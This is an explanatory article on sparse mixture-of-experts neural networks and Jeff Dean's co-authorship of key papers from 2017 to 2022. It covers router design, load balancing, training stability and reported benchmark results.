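# Jeff Dean's work on sparse mixture-of-experts models, 2017 to 2022

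## Sparse expert models and Dean's part in them

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A small trained network, the router, picks the experts. A dense model instead uses all of its parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, for every input. The parameter count is a rough measure of how much a network can store. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the router in a sparse language model usually picks experts separately for each token.

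Jeff Dean, a computer scientist who spent 27 years at Google, co-wrote three papers on sparse mixture-of-experts models: the 2017 paper that made them work at large scale, a 2022 study of how to train them reliably, and a 2022 review of the field. He also argued publicly that sparse activation was the way to make AI systems larger and more efficient. Part of his argument is simple arithmetic about how much computation each parameter requires, which predates all three papers.

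### Parameters held and parameters used

In a dense model, nearly every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for each token. Training adds a second pass to work out corrections, which multiplies the computation by a constant. The total computation for training is therefore roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples it. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, called this a "roughly quadratic blow-up" and wrote that advances in computing power were not keeping pace with it.

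The square holds only if model and data grow by the same factor. There is good reason to grow them together, since a large model with little data has too little to learn from. In *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) cite work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues from the same year, which found that making the best use of a fixed computing budget requires a closer balance of parameters and data than earlier estimates had suggested.

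Conditional computation switches parts of a network on or off depending on the input, so the amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters the model uses per token rather than how many it holds. One layer that Shazeer and colleagues tested had 256 experts of about 1 million parameters each (two grids of numbers, 512 by 1,024 and 1,024 by 512), and the router sent each token to 4 of them. The layer held about 256 million parameters but used only about 4 million per token, or one in 64. A dense layer of the same size would do 64 times the arithmetic. With 512 experts, the layer would hold twice as many parameters and still use about 4 million per token.

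The router's work grows with the number of experts because it scores every expert before choosing. But each score takes only 512 multiplications, so scoring 256 experts takes about 131,000, roughly 3 percent of the number the four chosen experts perform.

Despite this saving, computation still rises in proportion to the amount of training data, and the parts of the network outside the expert layer still run for every token. All 256 million parameters must also stay in some machine's memory, because the next token may use any of them.

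### From mixtures of experts to conditional computation

The earliest mixture-of-experts models were not sparse. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive mixtures of local experts*. Their gating network, the forerunner of the router, gave the experts weights that added up to 1 for each input, and the model's output was the weighted average of all the experts' outputs. The aim was for different experts to handle different regions of the input. This saved no computation, because even an expert with a tiny weight had to run. In these early designs each expert was a complete model, and the mixture was the whole system.

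Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, moved the mixture inside the network by stacking two layers of experts, each with its own gating network. Four experts in each layer gave sixteen possible combinations. They trained the model on images of handwritten digits shifted at random by up to four pixels. The first layer's experts came to divide the images by the digit's position and the second layer's by which digit it was, although the training did not specify this division.

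The experiment was weak evidence of a gain in accuracy. The largest stacked mixture had a test error of 1.42 percent, compared with 1.30 percent for a dense network with the same number of parameters and 1.33 percent for a version with one fixed expert in the second layer. The mixture also still ran every expert. Eigen and colleagues wrote that restricting it to the top few experts was a necessary next step, and noted that in 2003 Ronan Collobert and two co-authors had described a way to do this for a single layer.

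They also had a problem that Shazeer and colleagues would later encounter. The experts that did best on the first few examples received larger weights, which made them train more and increased their weights further, until the other experts received little weight. They addressed this with a hard cap, giving an expert zero weight for the current example whenever its running total of weight exceeded the average by a set margin. Keeping the use of experts roughly equal, now known as load balancing, has been part of the design of most such models since.

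Other researchers started with the on/off switch and studied how to train it. Neural network training calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the error, then adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. This calculation gives no useful signal for an on/off switch, because a slight change usually leaves the switch in the same position. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) compared several ways of estimating the missing signal in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. One was to pass the correction through the switch as though the switch were not there. They tested the estimators on a small network whose gates could turn off large parts of the computation.

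Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning*, proposed a large table of parameters, with gating units to select which ones to use. They left open how to train the gates, but suggested that it might be enough to train the selected parameters in the ordinary way and ignore the gates' effect on the selection, as long as the gates divided up the inputs reasonably well. Emmanuel Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, trained the gates by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). They illustrated conditional computation with the example of a network that needs to compute only its vehicle-detecting units when the input seems to show a car.

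### The five obstacles

Shazeer and colleagues judged that none of this had produced a large gain in model size, training time or quality. They blamed a combination of five problems.

**Branching.** Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, are much faster at arithmetic than at deciding which arithmetic to do. A network that made a separate decision for every unit would waste most of the chip's capacity. Most earlier researchers knew this, so they switched large blocks of the network on or off together.

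A sparse mixture-of-experts model splits each batch among its experts, so each expert processes fewer examples. This is less efficient because a processor has to load an expert's parameters from memory however few examples will use them. If 1,024 tokens arrive and each goes to 4 of 256 experts, the average expert receives 16.

Network bandwidth can limit sparse expert models. Large models are spread across many devices, so a token's data may have to move to another device to reach its expert. A cluster of GPUs can have thousands of times more capacity for arithmetic than for moving data between devices. Sending the data is worthwhile only if the expert does a great deal of computation on each number it receives.

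Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the model's error. Some schemes need extra terms in the loss to achieve the intended sparsity; Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used three. These terms train the model for something other than accuracy, and they can affect both its quality and the balance between experts.

The earlier studies used image datasets of at most 600,000 pictures. Shazeer and colleagues doubted that the labels on so few pictures carried enough information to train millions of parameters, let alone billions. The method's benefit is that it adds capacity with little extra computation, and extra capacity was of little use on datasets this small.

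The researchers who listed these obstacles were also proposing a solution to them, and they did not measure how much each had contributed to the disappointing results before 2017. The last point still matters, because it means those results were poor evidence against the idea. Three of the other obstacles (branching, batches and bandwidth) concern running a program efficiently on hardware, often across many machines, which is the kind of problem Dean had spent most of his career on.

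### Dean and the specialist models of 2015

According to a career summary on Google's research site, Dean joined the company in 1999 and helped design several of its large distributed systems, including MapReduce for processing data and BigTable and Spanner for storing it. In 2011 Dean co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. DistBelief and then TensorFlow followed, both systems for training neural networks across many machines. Shazeer and colleagues used TensorFlow for their 2017 experiments. Dean later became Google's chief scientist and held that post until August 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean left to start Discovery Loop, an independent company with Google as an investor. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, names Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le among the other founders. Both had written with Dean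 about expert models, Vinyals in 2015 and Le in 2017.

Dean took an early, if indirect, step toward sparse models in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper is known for distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one, but it also describes training specialist models. Google had an internal collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels, and its best model for them had taken about six months to train. Averaging several such models would have improved accuracy, but training them would have taken years. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean instead kept the existing model as a generalist and added 61 specialists. Each specialist was a copy of the generalist with further training on 300 classes that the generalist tended to confuse, such as makes of car or types of bridge, and it grouped all other classes into a single "dustbin"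 class. The specialists trained in days, independently of one another.

To classify an image, the system ran the generalist, took its most probable class, and ran only the specialists whose set included that class. Accuracy rose from 25.0 to 26.1 percent, a relative gain of 4.4 percent. About half the test images belonged to classes that no specialist covered, which held the average down. The relative gain was 3.4 percent when one specialist covered the correct class and 14.1 percent when ten or more did.

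This was conditional computation, since the input determined which parts of the system ran. But the generalist always ran in full, and each specialist was another whole network, so the gain in accuracy required more computation per image. The 2017 layer would instead add parameters while holding computation roughly fixed. The specialists also had no trained router. A clustering program had sorted the classes into groups beforehand, and the generalist's guess determined which specialists ran.

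Hinton, Dean and a third colleague deliberately avoided a trained router. In a true mixture of experts, they explained, each expert's share of the training data keeps shifting as the other experts change, and the gating network has to compare several experts on the same example before it can learn which to prefer. Both make the work hard to divide among machines. For that reason, they wrote, people rarely used mixtures of experts on huge and varied datasets, where the method might help most. Hinton and Dean also helped write the 2017 paper that addressed the use of mixtures of experts on such datasets.

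### Who wrote what

The 2022 training study is Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*. With it, the record of Dean's authorship is as follows.

| Paper | Dean's place among the authors | Authors with a mark for equal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | third of three | Hinton, Vinyals |
| Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | seventh of seven | Mirhoseini, Maziarz |
| Zoph and colleagues, 2022 | sixth of eight | Zoph, Bello, Fedus |
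| Fedus and colleagues, 2022 | second of three | Fedus, Zoph |

Dean is never first author on these papers and is never marked as an equal contributor. Noam Shazeer is first author of the 2017 paper, and a footnote describes Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz as "equally major contributors". Calling Dean the inventor of the sparse mixture-of-experts layer would contradict both the byline and the history. Shazeer and colleagues present their layer as building on the one by Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever.

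Dean's name is not on several of the papers that developed the method further. GShard (2020) and Switch Transformer (2021) brought expert layers into the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and GLaM (2021) was a large sparse language model from Google. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper, GShard, Switch Transformer and ST-MoE.

It is harder to tell how much Dean contributed to the work. The 2017 paper has no statement of who proposed the routing method, wrote the code or ran the experiments. Dean is listed last, a position that on machine learning papers often goes to a senior researcher who guided or supported the project, but can also reflect close technical work. In the career summary, Dean is described as one of the "co-creators" of distillation and one of the "primary designers and implementors" of TensorFlow, but claims only to have been "involved in a series of work"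 on sparse models.

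## The 2017 layer and the experiments that tested it

Shazeer and colleagues designed their layer to fit inside a larger network. It receives a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one word in its context, passes the vector to a few experts and combines their answers. With n experts, the output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and the program skips those experts.

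### How the router sets the weights

The router multiplies the input by a grid of trained numbers to get a score for each expert. It adds random noise from a bell curve to each score, and a second trained grid sets how much noise each score receives. The router keeps the k highest noisy scores and replaces the others with minus infinity. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by applying the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the discarded experts have zero weight.

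Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and -1, with no noise and k = 2. The router keeps the two highest scores, 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs only those two experts and adds 0.73 times the first expert's output to 0.27 times the second's.

The router trains with the rest of the network, by the usual gradient calculation. If the top score rises from 2 to 2.1, its weight rises from 0.73 to 0.75. That changes the output, and the resulting change in the error indicates whether the higher score was an improvement.

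With k = 1, only one score remains, and the softmax divides its exponential by itself, so the weight is 1 whatever the score. Changing the score has no effect on the output, so the prediction error gives the router no gradient to learn from. The 2017 design therefore needs at least two active experts. This restriction comes from choosing the experts before applying the softmax. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) applied the softmax to all the scores before choosing, and trained models with k = 1.

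Keeping only the top k also makes the output jump. If the third expert's score rose from 0.5 to just above 1, that expert would abruptly replace the second. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without intervention, the router tends to keep selecting the same few experts, and this imbalance reinforces itself. Eigen and colleagues had addressed the problem with a hard cap. The 2017 design instead adds two penalties to the loss, both calculated over a batch, which is the group of examples a model processes between parameter updates.

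An expert's importance is the sum of the weights it receives over the batch. The importance loss is the square of the coefficient of variation of these sums (their standard deviation divided by their mean), times a constant set by hand. It is zero when every expert has the same importance.

Experts of equal importance can still have very unequal workloads. An expert that receives 10 words with a weight of 0.9 each has an importance of 9, and so does one that receives 90 words with a weight of 0.1 each. But the second processes nine times as many words, and its device may run out of memory. The load loss has the same form as the importance loss but uses the number of words sent to each expert instead of the sum of their weights.

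A count of the words sent to an expert changes in whole steps, so training cannot use its gradient. The router's noise allows a smooth estimate. For each word and each expert, the program calculates the probability that the expert would be in the top k if the noise on its score were redrawn and the other scores stayed fixed. An expert's estimated load is the sum of these probabilities over the words. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give the third expert a 31 percent chance of selection, although the router would never select it without noise. Both trained grids start at zero, so the router initially chooses at random and the load is roughly even.

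Shazeer and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model with 256 experts, 4 of them active per word. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words.

With neither loss, perplexity was 39.8 and the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. The average expert in this model receives 1.6 percent of the words, so the busiest received about 28 percent. With both losses weighted at 0.1, perplexity fell to 35.6 and the busiest expert had only 1.14 times the average load. Either loss alone gave about the same perplexity (35.6 with importance, 35.7 with load), but with the importance loss alone the busiest expert still had 1.47 times the average load. The load loss therefore mainly helped spread work more evenly across the hardware.

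Without balancing, the model lost most of the benefit of the extra experts, since a balanced model with only 32 experts had a perplexity of 39.7. The exact strength of the penalties mattered little. Perplexity was 35.7 with both constants at 0.01 and again with both at 1. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found in *Slicing and Dicing*, a study of more than 2,000 training runs, that changing the balancing settings within a reasonable range similarly made little difference in Transformers.

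### Pooling the batches

If a device processes b words and sends each to k of n experts, the average expert receives kb/n words. The 256-expert language model trained on batches of about 300,000 words divided among 16 GPUs, or about 18,750 words per GPU. With k = 4, each GPU would load an expert's million parameters to process only about 293 words on average.

A common way to train on many devices is to put a full copy of the model on each. Shazeer and colleagues copied only the router and the ordinary layers to every device, and kept one copy of each expert across the cluster. The devices work in step, and each sends its words to whichever device holds the chosen expert. With d devices, each expert's share of the words becomes kbd/n, or about 4,690 in this case. That share stays constant if the number of devices grows in proportion to the number of experts, as do the memory and network traffic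 per device. They therefore aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, but had not yet attempted it.

These counts can include every word of every sentence only because the expert layer sits between LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process text one word at a time. Once the LSTM below has finished, the expert layer can process all the words together. Experts placed inside the LSTM could not do this.

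Pooling also means sending more data across the network. An expert with 512 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 512 outputs does about a million multiplications for the 1,024 numbers it receives and sends. That is 1,024 multiplications per number, equal to the width of its hidden layer, so wider experts make better use of a slow network.

### One billion words

The main public test used a standard collection of shuffled news sentences containing about 829 million words. Shazeer and colleagues placed an expert layer between two LSTM layers and varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping 4 active. Each LSTM layer used about 2 million multiply-and-add operations per word and the active experts used about 4 million, or about 8 million in total.

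The largest models had a two-level router, which chose 2 of 16 groups and then 2 experts in each chosen group. For models with 256 experts, perplexity was 36.0 using the two-level router and 35.7 using a single router.

The 4-expert model served as a control because all its experts ran on every word. Its perplexity was 45.0, compared with 44.7 to 46.1 for four other dense designs with similar computation, including one with a single wide expert and one with two extra LSTM layers. Dividing a layer into experts therefore made little difference by itself. Adding experts that were idle for most words reduced perplexity to 34.1 with 4,096 experts, 24 percent below the 4-expert model.

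The table includes results from a later experiment on 100 billion words. The parameter counts exclude the layers that turn words into vectors and back. The two perplexity columns use different test texts, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, 1 billion words, 10 passes | Perplexity, 100 billion words, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four LSTM layers, no experts | 8.4 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
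| 4 experts, all active | 8.4 | 45.0 | not tested |
| 32 experts | 37.8 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 256 experts, two-level router | 273 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 experts | 1,079 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 experts | 4,303 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 experts | 17,201 | not tested | 29.7 |
| 65,536 experts | 68,791 | not tested | 28.9 |
| 131,072 experts | 137,578 | not tested | 29.2 |

The best earlier model on this benchmark was a dense LSTM network that Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues published in 2016. It had a perplexity of 34.7 after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and used 151 million operations per word. The 4,096-expert model did slightly better with 8.9 million operations per word, about 6 percent as many.

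The saving in GPU time was smaller than the saving in operations, because the operation counts leave out the output layer, which handles a vocabulary of 793,471 words, and because the sparse model used its GPUs less efficiently. The sparse model trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs and the dense model for 59 hours on 32 GPUs of the same type, so the sparse model used about 13 percent as much GPU time.

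After 100 epochs the dense model reached 30.6, which the 4,096-expert model did not match in its 10 epochs. Shazeer and colleagues did not report training a sparse model for 100 epochs. They did train one for 10 epochs with 143 million operations per word, close to the dense model's budget, and it reached 28.0, better than the dense model's 100-epoch result.

### One hundred billion words

On the smaller dataset, the gains had nearly stopped by the time the expert layer passed 1 billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the models needed more data, so they built a corpus of about 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection. They again held computation at about 8 million operations per word, though the larger router raised it to 9.2 million in the model with 65,536 experts.

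Memory was a problem at this scale. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters, normally stores two running averages for every parameter, which triples the memory required. The researchers dropped one average and replaced the other with a compressed approximation. They also recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. These changes let them fit up to 1 billion parameters on each GPU.

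Perplexity fell 39 percent, from 47.0 for the dense baseline to 28.9 with 65,536 experts. After only 10 billion words of training, the difference between the two models had been 30 percent. This is good evidence that extra parameters help more when there is more data, and it supports the complaint that earlier researchers had tested conditional computation on datasets too small to show its benefit.

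At 131,072 experts, perplexity rose to 29.2. Shazeer and colleagues suggested too much sparsity as a possible cause. But they had kept the batch at about 2.5 million words, so each expert received only about 76 words per batch, half as many as in the next largest model. They blamed the unchanged batch size for a drop in hardware efficiency, from 0.72 to 0.30 trillion operations per second per GPU. The unchanged batch size may also have hurt learning. With one reported run of each model, a perplexity difference of 0.3 is weak evidence for any limit on the number of experts.

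The experiment also did not include a large dense model. It showed what extra parameters add to a network with a very small computing budget, but did not test how a dense network with ten or twenty times that budget would have done on the same text.

### Translation

For translation, Shazeer and colleagues modified GNMT, Google's neural translation system, which Dean had helped describe in an earlier paper. They cut its LSTM layers from 17 to 5 and added two expert layers, each with up to 2,048 experts. The new model had 8.7 billion parameters, up from 278 million in GNMT, but used fewer operations per word, 85 million instead of 214 million.

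They tested the sparse model on WMT'14, a public translation benchmark, and measured quality by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. From English to French, it scored 40.56. GNMT had scored 39.22, or 39.92 with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which the sparse model lacked. From English to German, the sparse model scored 26.03. GNMT had scored 24.91, or slightly less with the extra stage. They also reported a gain on Google's production translation data.

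This comparison is less controlled than the language modeling tests, because the two systems differed in depth and other details as well as in whether they had experts. The paper does include some controlled evidence. Perplexity on English to French translation kept improving as the number of experts rose toward 2,048 with computation held constant.

The single-pair models also used a different router. Because of a quirk in Google's infrastructure at the time, they ran faster if every expert received exactly the same number of words. Each expert therefore received its highest-scoring words from the batch, up to a fixed quota, so a word went to k experts on average rather than to exactly k. The models' scores are evidence for sparse expert layers in general, but little evidence for the noisy top-k router.

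The multilingual test did use the noisy router. Melvin Johnson, Dean and others had trained a single GNMT model on twelve language pairs, and it generally did worse than separate models for each pair. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 512 experts per expert layer on the same data. Their model had 19 percent lower perplexity than the multilingual GNMT and higher BLEU on 11 of the 12 pairs, with about half the operations per word. It also beat the separate models on 8 of the 12.

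The sparse model did worse than the multilingual GNMT on only one pair, English to Korean, where it scored 16.62, compared with 18.41 for the multilingual GNMT and 19.75 for the separate model. "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" attributes this to severe overtraining, since the training data repeated a small number of real examples many times for the rarer pairs. A model with 31 times as many parameters has more room to memorize such examples.

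Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Korean to English had the largest gain, at 5.84 points. The sparse model beat the separate models on all six pairs into English but on only two of the six from English. One possible reason is that all six pairs into English train the model to produce the same language.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Five months after the sparse LSTM paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a dense model that can process all the words of a training sentence in parallel. It outperformed the sparse LSTM on translation. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 from English to German with about a sixth of the sparse LSTM's training computation. The larger one scored 28.4 from English to German and 41.8 from English to French.

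This is consistent with the 2017 results on experts. A test at matched computation measures what additional experts contribute when the rest of the network is held fixed. It cannot show that experts are the best available improvement, and in 2017 replacing the LSTM was a better one for translation. It also cannot show how much experts would add to a Transformer, whose layers already do different work.

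Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared setup and found that most did not help. A mixture of experts was among the exceptions, lowering perplexity by about 5 percent. It needed about 5 percent more operations than the standard model and had 648 million parameters, against 223 million. On WMT'14 English to German, it gained only 0.32 BLEU. The comparison was not a fully independent check, because Shazeer was a co-author and the mixture of experts was one of several successful changes that had originated in the same code base.

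Li and colleagues found larger and more systematic benefits. In their Transformers with at least 50 million active parameters, even poorly configured expert models often beat dense ones at equal computation, and performance kept improving as they added experts. Expert models with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones unless they trained on more data. Splitting a dense layer into smaller pieces without adding parameters made it worse. Like the 4-expert control from 2017, this result shows that the benefit comes from the added parameters.

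The 2017 tests also showed little about how the benefit changes with the size of the underlying network, since most of them used the same small amount of computation per word. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained Transformers at six sizes and found that experts helped at all of them, but less as the dense part grew. The 2017 figures show a faint sign of this. About 4 billion parameters of experts cut perplexity by 24 percent at 8 million operations per word, and by 19 percent at roughly 145 million. Clark and colleagues warned against extrapolating from a single size.

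Models that use the same amount of computation can also differ in speed and memory use. In *OLMoE* (2024), a Transformer with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion used about a third of the computation to match a dense model, but got there only about twice as fast because it used more memory. Not counting the layers that turn words into vectors and back, the largest sparse model of 2017 had about 16,000 times as many parameters as its dense control, all of which had to be stored in memory.

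Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, removed that advantage by giving sparse and dense Transformers the same total parameters and the same training computation. The sparse models could still outperform the dense ones with about 20 percent of their parameters active. They did so by processing more tokens, since each token required less computation, and reusing training text avoided the need for a larger dataset.

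## The 2022 stability experiments and the review of the field

Fedus and colleagues compared the Switch Transformer, which runs one expert per token, with T5, a family of dense Transformers from Google. A Switch model with 64 experts used the same computation per token as the smaller T5-Base, but matched its 450,000-step performance after 60,000 steps, in about a seventh of the time. It also trained 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as much computation per token.

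Two problems appeared at larger model sizes. Some training runs diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply instead of falling. Models that predicted text better did not always perform better after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

Divergence did not increase with parameter count. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, trained stably. Switch-XXL had only 395 billion parameters but did about seven times as much arithmetic per sequence, and it was sometimes unstable. The researchers stopped training it early.

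That partly trained Switch-XXL already predicted text better than T5-XXL, the dense model with matching computation. After fine-tuning, it scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where T5 had scored 89.3. The comparison is not quite fair because Switch-XXL had been trained on only half as much text, and it beat T5-XXL on three tests of factual recall. Switch-C is a clearer example of a model that did worse after fine-tuning than its text prediction would suggest. It predicted text about as well as Switch-XXL but scored 87.7 on a reading test where Switch-XXL scored 89.6. The smaller Switch models did not have this problem, and Switch-Base beat T5-Base on SuperGLUE by 4.4 points.

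### The router z-loss

Zoph and colleagues, including Dean, traced the divergence partly to rounding. Neural networks are often trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Its representable values are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

A router is sensitive to such gaps because it takes exponentials of its scores. If ten experts score 128 and an eleventh scores 128.5, the eleventh should receive a weight of 0.142. But bfloat16 cannot represent 128.5 and rounds it to 128, so all eleven experts tie and the weight falls to 0.091, an error of 36 percent. Since the weight multiplies the expert's output, the error passes into the rest of the network.

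The Switch Transformer already ran the router's own calculations in a 32-bit format, whose gaps are 65,536 times smaller. That rescued a 32-expert model that diverged in pure bfloat16, with no loss of speed, but it was not enough for the largest models. Zoph and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large scores, the router z-loss:

L = (1/B) × Σᵢ [log(e^xᵢ₁ + e^xᵢ₂ + … + e^xᵢₙ)]²

Here B is the number of tokens, n is the number of experts, and xᵢⱼ is the score of expert j for token i. The logarithm lies between the highest score and that score plus log n, so it grows with the scores. Training minimizes the sum of the prediction loss, the load-balancing loss, and 0.001 times this penalty.

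In the example with eleven experts, the logarithm is about 130.5 and its square about 17,000, so the penalty adds 17 to a loss that would otherwise be around 2. Subtracting 128 from every score does not change the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The penalty then adds only 0.006, and bfloat16 can represent the remaining 0.5 exactly. The router can therefore shrink its scores without changing its choices. Capping high scores would not help, because the cap is applied after the rounding and introduces its own error.

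### Testing the remedies

Small models rarely diverge and the largest cost too much to train repeatedly, so Zoph and colleagues used a mid-sized model with 32 experts per expert layer. They trained it for 20,000 steps on multilingual text, which made divergence more likely. They ran the baseline six times and each remedy three times. They measured quality as the negative natural logarithm of perplexity, so figures closer to zero are better.

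| Change to the model | Stable runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4 of 6 | -1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | -1.741 |
| Random noise in the router | 3 of 3 | -1.777 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 3 of 3 | -1.822 |
| Plain layers in place of gated ones | 3 of 3 | -1.849 |
| No trained scale in normalization | 3 of 3 | -2.020 |
| Tighter clipping of parameter updates | 3 of 3 | -4.206 |

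Tighter update clipping kept the model stable by almost preventing it from learning. The model's perplexity was about 67, compared with 5.8 for the baseline. The z-loss was the only remedy that did not reduce quality. Its apparent gain of 0.014 is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to call the quality unchanged.

These are very few runs. If a third of baseline runs diverge, three in a row would all be stable by chance about 30 percent of the time. All 18 modified runs were stable, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so at least some of the changes must have helped, but this does not show that the z-loss was one of them. Better evidence for the z-loss comes from the large model that Zoph and colleagues later trained with it, which did three times as much arithmetic per sequence as Switch-XXL. But that was only one model, and it differed from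 Switch-XXL in other ways.

### Why fine-tuning went wrong

Zoph and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. They fine-tuned a sparse model with 4.1 billion parameters and a dense model with 0.8 billion that used roughly the same amount of computation. On a task with more than 100,000 examples, the sparse model learned the training set faster and scored several points higher on held-out questions. On a task with 250 examples, the sparse model again learned faster, but the dense model did better on held-out questions.

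The wider results fit this explanation. After training on a mixture of tasks, the sparse model scored 87.4 on SuperGLUE and the dense one 85.1. The sparse model did worse on only the two smallest tasks, which had 250 and 259 examples, by about 2 points each.

Fine-tuning settings also mattered. Zoph and colleagues tested different values of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the sparse model's average SuperGLUE score across the other settings from 84.9 to 85.9 and lowered the dense model's average from 84.7 to 84.0. A researcher who kept the rate that suited the dense model would have seen almost no benefit from the experts. Zoph and colleagues also recommended small batches for sparse models, but the evidence for this is weak. The smallest batches beat the largest by only 0.3 points on average, and the best single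 result came from the largest.

Fine-tuning only the expert layers worked badly, even though they held about 80 percent of the parameters. Fine-tuning everything else worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and used less memory.

### The 269-billion-parameter model

The final model, ST-MoE-32B, had 269 billion parameters and 64 experts in each expert layer. It used about as much computation as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. It had about a sixth as many parameters as Switch-C but did more than 20 times as much arithmetic per sequence. Zoph and colleagues trained it on 1.5 trillion tokens.

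ST-MoE set records on a range of fine-tuned tasks. It scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, above the previous best of 90.9 and about a point above the estimate for humans. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it raised the record from 81.4 to 86.5. But on the reading test on which Switch-C had done poorly, it scored 90.8, slightly below the older T5-XXL's 91.3.

These results show that a large sparse model could fine-tune well, which had been in doubt. They do not measure how much the experts contributed, because Zoph and colleagues did not train a matching 32-billion-parameter dense model, and the earlier record holders differed in data, size and training method. The controlled comparison was at the smaller size.

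### A review by participants

Later in 2022, Dean, Fedus and Zoph wrote a review of the field that contains no new experiments. They described selected studies and drew lessons from them, but did not pool the results or set out a procedure for selecting papers. They had also written several of the central papers themselves, so the review's agreement with those papers is not independent confirmation.

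The review does include unfavorable results from outsiders. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues found in 2021 that sparse models fine-tuned worse than dense ones on several tasks and that their advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of text. A more favorable outside result came from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test of language models. There, sparse models' confidence matched their accuracy about as closely as dense models' did with ten times the computation.

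The review also gets one detail of the 2017 work wrong when it describes the model with 131,072 experts as generalizing worse than smaller variants. After 100 billion words of training, only one smaller variant, with 65,536 experts, did better.

### Matching tokens with experts

The most useful part of the review is its classification of routing methods. Router scores form a table with a row for each expert and a column for each token.

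In the most common family of routing methods, which includes the noisy router of 2017 and the Switch Transformer, the program picks the highest-scoring experts for each token. The hardware requires a fixed limit on how many tokens each expert can receive, so popular experts can overflow. With 1,024 tokens, 32 experts and 25 percent slack, the limit is 40 tokens per expert, and any further tokens skip the layer. These methods therefore need a load-balancing loss.

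In another family of methods, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens up to a quota. This gives every expert the same amount of work, but a token may get several experts or none. Fedus and colleagues credit this reversal to a 2022 paper by Yanqi Zhou and colleagues, although the strictly balanced router in the 2017 translation models had already done much the same. The method is awkward for generating text because whether an expert takes an early word can depend on later words. Zoph and colleagues saw this problem with a related scheme that gave high-scoring tokens priority when an expert was full. The part of the model that generates the output learned to exploit information about future tokens.

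Global assignment matches all the tokens to experts at once, looking for the highest total score that still gives every expert an equal share. Clark and colleagues compared a fast approximation of this method with a router trained by reinforcement learning and with a fixed rule, which picked an expert using the remainder when a token's number in the vocabulary was divided by the number of experts. Global assignment did best overall, but even the fixed rule clearly beat dense models, so much of the benefit does not depend on learning which expert to use.

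The number of experts per token is a separate choice. The 2017 router needed at least two, but the Switch Transformer's router can learn with one because it applies the softmax before discarding any scores. For example, if the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and -1, the top expert's weight is 0.61, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by this weight. Raising the top score to 2.1 raises the weight to 0.63, so the router has a gradient to learn from.

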